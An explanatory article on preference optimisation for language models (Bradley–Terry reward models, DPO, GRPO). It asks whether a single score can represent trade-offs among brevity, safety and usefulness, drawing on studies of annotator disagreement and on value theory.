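# Preference optimisation when a prompt has several valid answers: can one score capture brevity, safety and usefulness?

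## How does preference optimisation turn a choice between two answers into one number?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This alone does not make it a good assistant, because probable text can be false, harmful or irrelevant. Developers therefore add a later stage in which people, or increasingly other language models, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all had this kind of training.

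The standard methods convert comparisons between responses into a scalar score, one number for each response, and train the model to favour responses with high scores. Many prompts have several valid answers, meaning responses that a competent judge would accept as correct and appropriate. Someone who types "My kitchen drain is blocked. What should I do?" might be well served by a full guide or by a single line. These two answers differ in qualities such as usefulness, safety or brevity, but the score still has to place them on a single scale.

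### From a preference pair to a score

Preference optimisation starts with preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the training set's 33,000 prompts yielded many times that number of pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

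A reward model then learns to predict a response's score. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which produces next-word probabilities, and trained the model to read a prompt and a response and output one number. When contractors evaluated the finished systems, they also noted separately whether a response invented facts, ignored a constraint in the instruction or gave harmful advice. The reward model's training formula uses only which response ranked higher, not notes of this kind.

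No contractor ever supplied a score, so something has to link choices to numbers. That link is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. (The Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same formula.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for a reward model. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

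$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap counts: scores of 4 and 3 predict the same choices as scores of 104 and 103.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer unknown scores from known choices. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward model's score for the preferred response and $r_l$ is its score for the other. If the model scores the preferred response one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that response one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the training step shifts the scores further in favour of the preferred response. Minimising the loss over the whole dataset means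 finding the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The Bradley–Terry model treats two answers with the same score as interchangeable, whatever their qualities. Each beats the other half the time, and both have the same chance against any third answer. Suppose the full guide to the drain and the one-line reply both score 2. The model then gives them the same chance of beating a long guide with a mistake in it, even if the full guide would actually win more often. A 50% split is also ambiguous, since it could come from judges who are all indifferent or from two camps who firmly disagree.

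Score gaps also add up. If $A$ beats $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 73% of the time, then $A$ must beat $C$ 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This is convenient because annotators can't compare every pair of answers. But it is a strong assumption when $A$ and $B$ differ mainly in length while $B$ and $C$ differ mainly in safety.

The zero point of these scores is arbitrary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that adding the same constant to the scores of all the responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, and that the constant can differ between prompts. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by contractors averaged zero, but that was a convention. So a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show that the first answer is better, and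 preference pairs alone do not set a cut-off above which answers are valid. If a reward model scores the long guide above the one-liner, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether both were fine or both were bad.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any transformation of its scores that preserves the order is acceptable. They proposed training ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative, and compared the approaches across more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Their argument holds when a developer generates several responses and keeps the top one, but it holds less well for training a policy, where the size of the gap between scores has a large effect, as the next part shows.

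Instead of starting from pairs, developers could ask for ratings and train a model to predict them directly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) collects earlier comparisons of the two approaches, and the results are mixed. Training on pairs gave better accuracy than predicting values directly in one study of mathematical reasoning, but neither approach was consistently ahead on Atari games. Switching to overall ratings would not solve the present problem anyway, because an overall rating is also a single number.

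### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The usual objective is to raise its average score without letting it drift far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the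 penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. A recent survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), presents the field's three foundational methods as different ways of solving this problem.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The new policy gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by the exponential of its score over $\beta$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal scores therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced long guides ten times as often as one-liners and the two score the same, the new policy will also produce long guides ten times as often.

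When two responses have different scores, the gap between their probabilities under the new policy depends heavily on $\beta$, a constant the developer picks. Suppose two responses were equally probable to begin with and one scores a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy produces the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other, a split of 73% to 27%, which matches the split among the judges. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so a mild preference among judges can become a near certainty in the policy. Both settings are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 5 in one of their experiments.

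Nobody can compute the exact solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Ouyang and colleagues approximated it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither the sampling nor a separate reward model. Its derivation takes four steps.

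1. Start from the exact solution above, which gives the best policy for any score.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the score instead: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels out of the gap. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute.
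4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

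Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response relative to the reference policy and halved that of the other. With $\beta = 1$, the implied score gap is 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift implies only a 53% preference, so the policy has to move much further to fit a clear preference in the data.

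DPO removes the separate reward model but still gives each answer a scalar score, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. DPO therefore keeps the same assumptions about interchangeable answers and additive gaps. It performed well in their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

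Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, compares responses in larger groups. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses (64 in the original experiments) and a reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the adjusted scores are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training raises the probability of responses above the average and lowers that of responses below it, with a KL penalty as before. PPO estimates the expected score with a second network about as large as the policy, whereas GRPO uses the group average. An acceptable response can still fall below the average if the others in its group score higher.

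### Prompts with several valid answers

This is often harmless in mathematics, where a problem usually has one correct result and a response that misses it should be penalised. It causes trouble when a prompt has several valid answers, which may differ in their content (which of many tips they give), their form (a list or a paragraph), or how much they include.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give the most direct estimate of how common prompts with several valid answers are. They started with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and kept the 37,426 opening queries that were in English, free of toxic content, between 15 and 200 characters long and addressed to GPT-4 models. They then used GPT-4o to sort these by whether a query called for one specific answer or allowed several different, equally valid ones. It classified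 26,070 (about 70%) as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The other 2,500 or so dropped out, presumably as greetings or gibberish. The dataset built from the open-ended queries is called Infinity-Chat.

Because a language model did the sorting, Jiang and colleagues had people check a sample. Three annotators reviewed each of 100 queries that GPT-4o had labelled open-ended, and the majority agreed with the label for 89 of them. Annotators estimated that a query had three or more reasonable answers in about 81% of cases and more than 20 in about 35%. The sample included only queries with the open-ended label, so the check could find queries that had been given it wrongly but not open-ended queries that GPT-4o had missed.

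The 70% figure may not hold for other prompts and users. The length filter excluded prompts with a pasted document or a long piece of code, which may be less open-ended, and the users were people who happened to be talking to GPT-4 through one public service. However, the sorting also counted some prompts as closed-ended even though they have several valid answers. One asks whether a single cell is visible under a microscope. A single fact settles that, but "yes" and a three-sentence explanation are both valid answers, and they differ in brevity and usefulness. Another asks for a thank-you email with prescribed contents, which could be worded in many ways. Open-ended prompts were also more common in an older set that Ouyang and colleagues gathered from OpenAI's customers, where open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts, and classification and question answering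 only about 18%.

In Infinity-Chat, 58% of the open-ended queries asked for creative writing, where the choice between valid answers is largely a matter of taste. About 19% asked for help with solving a problem (a query could fall into several categories). The blocked drain query is of this second kind, and its answers differ in what they accomplish and what they risk, as well as in style. The four possible replies below have invented scores out of 10 for each quality. Higher is always better, so a high score for brevity means a short answer.

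| Answer to "My kitchen drain is blocked. What should I do?" | Usefulness | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long guide | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium answer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| One-line answer | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Brief tip that recommends a caustic cleaner, without a warning | 10 | 2 | 8 |

In preference training, an annotator reads two of the replies and returns one label, and any weighing of usefulness against brevity happens in the annotator's head. No explicit step fixes a weight for each column and adds the columns up, though a developer could do this. The long guide, the medium answer and the one-line answer are all valid. The table includes the caustic-cleaner tip because its validity is in doubt. It may well clear the drain fastest, but a reader who follows it without gloves could get a chemical burn, and competent judges might differ on whether to accept it.

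## How often do people disagree about valid answers, and what do reward models make of it?

Two annotators comparing the long drain guide with the one-line answer might well choose differently. Public datasets used to hide how often this happens, because they had a single annotator per pair or merged several votes into one label before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two of these datasets and used them to study when people disagree and how reward models score the answers in those cases.

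MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing the better response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The prompts in both datasets come mainly from real conversations with chatbots.

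A pair of responses has diverging preferences if annotators disagree about which is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. This applies to 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it used data that overstated how much the annotators agreed.

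### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs to find out why annotators disagreed, and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause | What differs between the responses | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
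| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader is assumed to know | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt is answered | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Whether a request is treated as harmful | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model claims to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
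| Comply or refuse | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Falsehoods or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Both answers are valid, and people differ in how much detail they want. If the samples are representative, verbosity contributes to disagreement on about 15% of all pairs in MultiPref and 11% in HelpSteer2. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but that is compatible with a large minority preferring shorter ones.

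Disagreements over safety and over how to refuse appear only in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests. Annotators could agree that a model should refuse but disagree about whether it should then lecture the user, suggest professional help or say nothing more.

These percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset, then three of them coded another 50 from each to test agreement. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6 on both datasets. With samples this small, a figure such as 38% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

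### Is the disagreement just noise?

Developers who take a majority vote usually assume that one response is better and that the dissenting annotators made a mistake. If this is right, a reward model should score the majority's choice clearly higher, because a vote of three to one is good evidence that it is better. But if annotators have different tastes, the same vote means that about a quarter of them prefer the other answer.

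*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. It cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose that four annotators share the same preferences, but each makes enough random errors to contradict themselves on a quarter of repeated questions. Each of them is then wrong about 15% of the time, and at least one of the four will dissent on about 47% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. The four tasks did not involve choosing between chatbot responses, so the calculation is only a guide, but it means that neither the rate of disagreement nor the low kappa can rule out noise.

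Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and readings of an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, while errors played a part in only 14% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. However, the error category covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. It doesn't cover annotators who were tired and clicked the wrong button. When two responses differ greatly in length, someone classifying the disagreement can also always attribute it to length, even if that wasn't the reason. So the small share of errors is weaker evidence against noise than it first appears.

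Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as annotator mistakes. In about 15% of MultiPref pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 pairs in the test data, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and at least one other significantly preferred the second. Four votes per pair show the spread of opinion only roughly, but Jiang and colleagues collected more for Infinity-Chat, the set of open-ended queries described earlier. They took 50 of its prompts, sampled ten pairs of responses for each, and collected 25 independent judgements per pair, or 12,500 in all. If everyone shared one preference and made a mistake 15% of the time, the votes would cluster around 21 to 4. Instead, they were often widely spread, and for some pairs they were close to even across all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. People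 who are indifferent between two answers might split evenly, but they have little reason to report a strong preference for either.

The votes probably reflect a good deal of both annotator error and differences in taste. Asking the same annotators the same question again would separate the two more directly, but Zhang and colleagues used only existing votes. The rest of the evidence makes it unlikely that error explains most of the strong disagreements, especially on open-ended prompts.

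### How firmly do reward models take sides?

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label separately. They tested the models on roughly 500 held-out pairs per dataset and recorded the Bradley–Terry probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

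| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

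A value near 0.8 is plausible for a contested pair, since it is close to the 75% that a three-to-one vote would suggest. But the models gave nearly the same value to pairs on which annotators agreed. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave slightly higher values to contested pairs, and the highest values to those with significant preferences on both sides.

Training on every vote shrank the score gaps for all kinds of pairs, including those with a clear winner. Including both labels for a contested pair should lead the model to a small gap for that pair, but the model became less confident in general without learning where its confidence was misplaced.

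The row for ties suggests why. Reward models gave smaller score gaps to pairs that most annotators considered equally good, so they can detect when two responses are close. But a contested pair often contains two very different responses, such as the two answers about the necklace, and a model that has learned to reward detail or formatting will score them far apart. The models didn't give contested pairs equal scores, which would at least have reflected an even split among annotators.

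Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict the 1-to-5 ratings directly. With majority labels, the average gap was 0.81 points on agreed pairs, 0.71 on contested ones and 0.41 on ties. This is a better separation, but the gap rose to 0.83 on pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

When a reward model scores one valid answer clearly above another, policy training with a weak KL penalty magnifies the gap, as the earlier example showed. Users who prefer the lower-scoring answer might then almost never see it.

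### Predicting a spread of scores

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a distributional reward model, which predicts how much annotators' scores for a response will vary as well as how high they will be on average. Each response $A$ gets a mean $\mu_A$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

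The correlation $\rho$ accounts for an annotator's tendency to give similar responses similar scores. During training, the researchers estimated it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They then divided the distribution of score differences into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for $A$, and anything higher as a significant preference for $A$, with matching negative cut-offs for $B$. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators giving that label, and training brings these shares close to the real ones.

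Suppose two answers have the same mean and $\rho$ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call a tie. If both are 2, it predicts that only 14% will call a tie, while 30% will significantly prefer one answer and another 30% will significantly prefer the other. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases, so its scores wouldn't distinguish the cases.

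Zhang and colleagues tested how well each approach could pick out pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two scores as the sign of a contested pair, and the results were slightly worse than guessing, between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nemotron with 70 billion, did no better, with 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

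The mean-and-spread model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response annotators preferred as accurately as the ordinary models did. On HelpSteer2, a different model reached 0.648 by predicting the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 and flagging responses that were likely to get both a 1 and a 5. It may have done better because a distribution over five ratings can have a peak at each end, while a normal curve can only represent two opposed camps as one wide peak. The best distributional model on each dataset beat the ordinary models by about 0.16 in AUROC.

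An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, since the model gets about one in three such comparisons wrong. The paper also does not train a policy on these richer scores. It suggests using them to find contested pairs, which is cheaper than collecting several votes for every pair. Developers could then remove the contested pairs or treat them separately.

### Prompts with several correct answers

People can disagree about a question that has one correct answer, so a contested pair does not necessarily come from a prompt with several valid answers. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early and much smaller study, tested for such prompts directly. It drew 150 pairs from six preference datasets and had three annotators judge whether each prompt allowed several correct answers. By majority vote, the prompts in 106 pairs did, and those in the other 44 had one correct answer.

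The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged the three estimates. They compared these averages with the predictions of a reward model built on DeBERTa-V3, a small language model. It was the most downloaded reward model on the Hugging Face platform at the time.

The correlation between the model's predictions and the estimated vote was 0.802 where one answer was correct and 0.572 where several were. Samples of this size would rarely produce such a difference by chance, but part of it may arise because correlation tends to be lower when there is less variation to track. This would be the case for prompts with several correct answers if people split close to evenly over two right answers but nearly ten to nothing over a right and a wrong one. As a check, the predicted share of the vote was off by an average of 26 percentage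 points where several answers were correct and 16 where one was. Performance was weakest on datasets that the reward model had not seen in training, where the correlation for prompts with several correct answers was 0.251, though this group had only 34 pairs.

Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to improve the reward model through margin regularisation, which asks for a wide gap only when people are likely to agree. Collecting new human votes for whole training sets would have been very expensive, so they had Llama-3 70B, a larger language model, vote ten times on each training pair. With $n$ votes, each counted as $j'_i = 0$ or $1$ depending on the response chosen, the margin is

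$$m = \frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} j'_i - \frac{n}{2}\right|}{n/2}.$$

A vote of ten to nothing gives a margin of 1, nine to one gives 0.8, and five to five gives 0. The margin $m$ is subtracted inside the usual loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$. If the preferred response is already one point ahead, the loss is 0.69 when the vote was unanimous and 0.31 when it was evenly split, so training pushes harder for a wide gap on the unanimous pair. But a margin of 0 doesn't pull the scores of an evenly split pair together, because it leaves the usual loss unchanged, and that loss still falls whenever the original winner moves further ahead.

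The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers and barely changed on the others. The average error fell from 26 to 23 points. These gains are encouraging but small, and they varied across the six datasets. On PRISM, a set of conversations with people from many countries, the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658, while on WebGPT it fell from 0.677 to 0.637. Each dataset contributed only 25 pairs. The study also relies on guesses from three people and votes from one language model, which may not vary the way a real population does. The results suggest that the problem exists and that estimates of disagreement contain useful information, but they don't prove that a particular fix works.

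### Reward models against the average of 25 people

Infinity-Chat allows a similar comparison with a better estimate of what people think, because it averages 25 human judgements for each pair. Jiang and colleagues tested six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, along with several language models used as judges. For each of the 500 pairs, they compared the gap between the model's two scores with the average human preference, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the model and the humans rank the pairs identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They repeated this on subsets of pairs, such as the 65% that annotators most often called similar in quality and the 65% with the most disagreement.

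| Source of the scores | All 500 pairs | 65% most similar in quality | 65% most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model (8B parameters) | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| Nemotron reward model (70B) | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.035 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 0.172 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o as judge of overall quality | 0.239 | 0.204 | 0.032 |

Jiang and colleagues take the fall in correlation from left to right as evidence that reward models and judges are poorly calibrated where answers are similar or people disagree. Much of the fall may instead come from how they chose the subsets. Removing the pairs with a clear winner narrows the range of human preferences, which lowers a correlation even if the model is no worse on the remaining pairs. If human preferences followed a bell curve, dropping the 35% of pairs furthest from an even split would roughly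 halve the spread, and this alone would lower a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.22. The Tulu 3 model's correlation fell to 0.17 on the disputed pairs, which is not much lower. With 325 pairs in each subset, correlations below about 0.11 are also hard to distinguish from zero.

The column for all 500 pairs does not have this problem, and its numbers are low. These reward models had done well on a standard benchmark, but on open-ended prompts most of their scores correlated only weakly with the average judgement of 25 people. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, scoring each response by the probability that various language models assigned to its text. These scores did better, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.46 with human preferences. Only the Tulu 3 reward model was in that range. Most of the reward models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

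Developers also use language models as judges to decide which finished model is best. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, which allow it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often in contested pairs than in agreed ones (57.3% against 64.6%), but it still did so in 65.0% of contested pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

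When annotators were split between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When a prompt was ambiguous, a judge that scored single responses out of ten gave an average of 8.5 to those that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant. Either approach could be valid, but this kind of scoring would mark down a model that its developer had deliberately trained to ask first.

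Zhang and colleagues used their distributional model to look for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of the 50 prompts that it rated most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of these, one model asked for clarification, and its response lost in five.

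## Are brevity, safety and usefulness comparable on one scale?

Hiring only one annotator would remove disagreement between annotators, but a scalar score might still misdescribe her view of the drain answers, even if she were careful and never tired. She might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Or she might think that neither of two answers is better without thinking that they are equally good, which a score cannot record.

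### What a score requires of one judge

A score represents a judge's preferences if it is higher for one answer than another exactly when she prefers that answer. Her preferences must then be complete, meaning that for any two answers she either prefers one or finds them equally good. They must also be transitive, meaning that if she finds $A$ at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, she finds $A$ at least as good as $C$. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that such preferences have a continuous score even over options that vary smoothly, such as quantities of goods, provided that the preferences are also continuous. Preferences are continuous if, whenever she prefers $A$ to $B$, she still does after any small enough change to either.

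If a judge puts safety absolutely first and uses usefulness only to break exact ties, her preferences violate continuity. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. No single score can reproduce this ordering when both qualities can take any value on a continuous scale. Written answers, however, are made from a finite set of characters, so they could in principle all be listed. For options that can be listed, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that a score exists. If the judge grades both qualities in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11 × safety + usefulness reproduces her ordering, because one extra point of safety outweighs the largest possible difference in usefulness.

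An additive score, which grades each quality separately and sums the results, requires more:

$$r = v_U(\text{usefulness}) + v_S(\text{safety}) + v_B(\text{brevity}).$$

In a weighted sum, each $v$ is a weight times a grade. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work on such choices, sets out the main extra condition, preferential independence. Two qualities are preferentially independent of a third if the judge makes the same trade-offs between them whatever the level of the third. With three qualities, this has to hold for every pair.

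Suppose the judge is deciding whether a drain answer should include a warning about gloves and fumes. The warning raises safety from 5 to 8 and lowers brevity from 8 to 5. If the answer describes an effective method that readers are likely to try, with a usefulness of 9, she wants the warning. If it is so vague that nobody could act on it, with a usefulness of 2, she would rather have the shorter version. The usefulness term is the same with and without the warning, so it cancels. Her first choice therefore requires

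$$v_S(8)+v_B(5) > v_S(5)+v_B(8),$$

and her second requires the opposite. No three functions can satisfy both.

A developer might restore independence by redefining safety as expected harm, which is already low for an answer that nobody will follow. But annotators would then have to judge an answer's usefulness before grading its safety, which separate grades were meant to avoid. A score that isn't a sum avoids this problem, because a reward model scores the whole answer at once and could in principle learn that warnings matter more in effective advice. So a failure of independence counts against adding up separate grades, but not against using a single score.

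The value of brevity also depends on who is asking and why. Someone with dirty water running across the floor needs one short instruction, while someone whose drain has blocked for the third time this month probably wants an explanation. A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so it can give brevity more weight for some prompts than for others. But these two people might send the same prompt, and the model would then have to give brevity the same weight for both.

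Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe a similar pattern in the brain. One region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, may represent different rewards on something like a common scale, but food has a higher value on that scale when an animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty. They take these shifts in relative value as evidence against explaining behaviour by a single objective. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a single score could take hunger and thirst as inputs. The drain score has a more practical problem, because the model has not been told about the water on the floor.

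### Neither better, worse nor equal

Even a judge who knows who is asking may be unable to rank two answers. Philosophers call two things incommensurable in value when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, gives an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

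The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. It applies to the long drain guide and the one-line answer.

1. The judge finds neither the guide nor the one-liner better.
2. An editor cuts ten needless words from the guide. The trimmed guide is better than the original.
3. The trimmed guide is still not better than the one-liner.
4. If the original guide and the one-liner were equally good, anything better than the guide would also be better than the one-liner. The trimmed guide is not, so they were never equally good.

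A scalar score cannot satisfy all of these premises. If neither of the two original answers scores higher, they have the same score. The trimmed guide scores higher than the original guide, so it must also score higher than the one-liner, which contradicts the third premise. The argument for preferences is older than Raz's example. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later helped set out the conditions for additive scores.

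To see how this could affect training, suppose the judge has to pick a winner each time and sees every pair of the three answers equally often. She picks the trimmed guide over the original 95% of the time. When either guide is paired with the one-liner, she has no basis for choosing and picks at random. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are then about 0.66 for the trimmed guide, 0 for the one-liner and −0.66 for the original.

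| Comparison | How often the judge picks the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed guide or original guide | 95% | 79% |
| Trimmed guide or one-liner | 50% | 66% |
| One-liner or original guide | 50% | 66% |

The fitted model underestimates the one preference she has and predicts two that she doesn't have. This is partly because the Bradley–Terry formula treats a reliable choice as a sign of a large gap in value. Cutting ten words is a small improvement, but it is easy to notice because the two guides are otherwise identical. A more flexible model, in which the scores of similar answers are correlated as in the mean-and-spread model described earlier, could fit these choices with a single average score per answer. However, it would still rank the trimmed guide above the one-liner, because it would give the trimmed guide a very slightly higher average.

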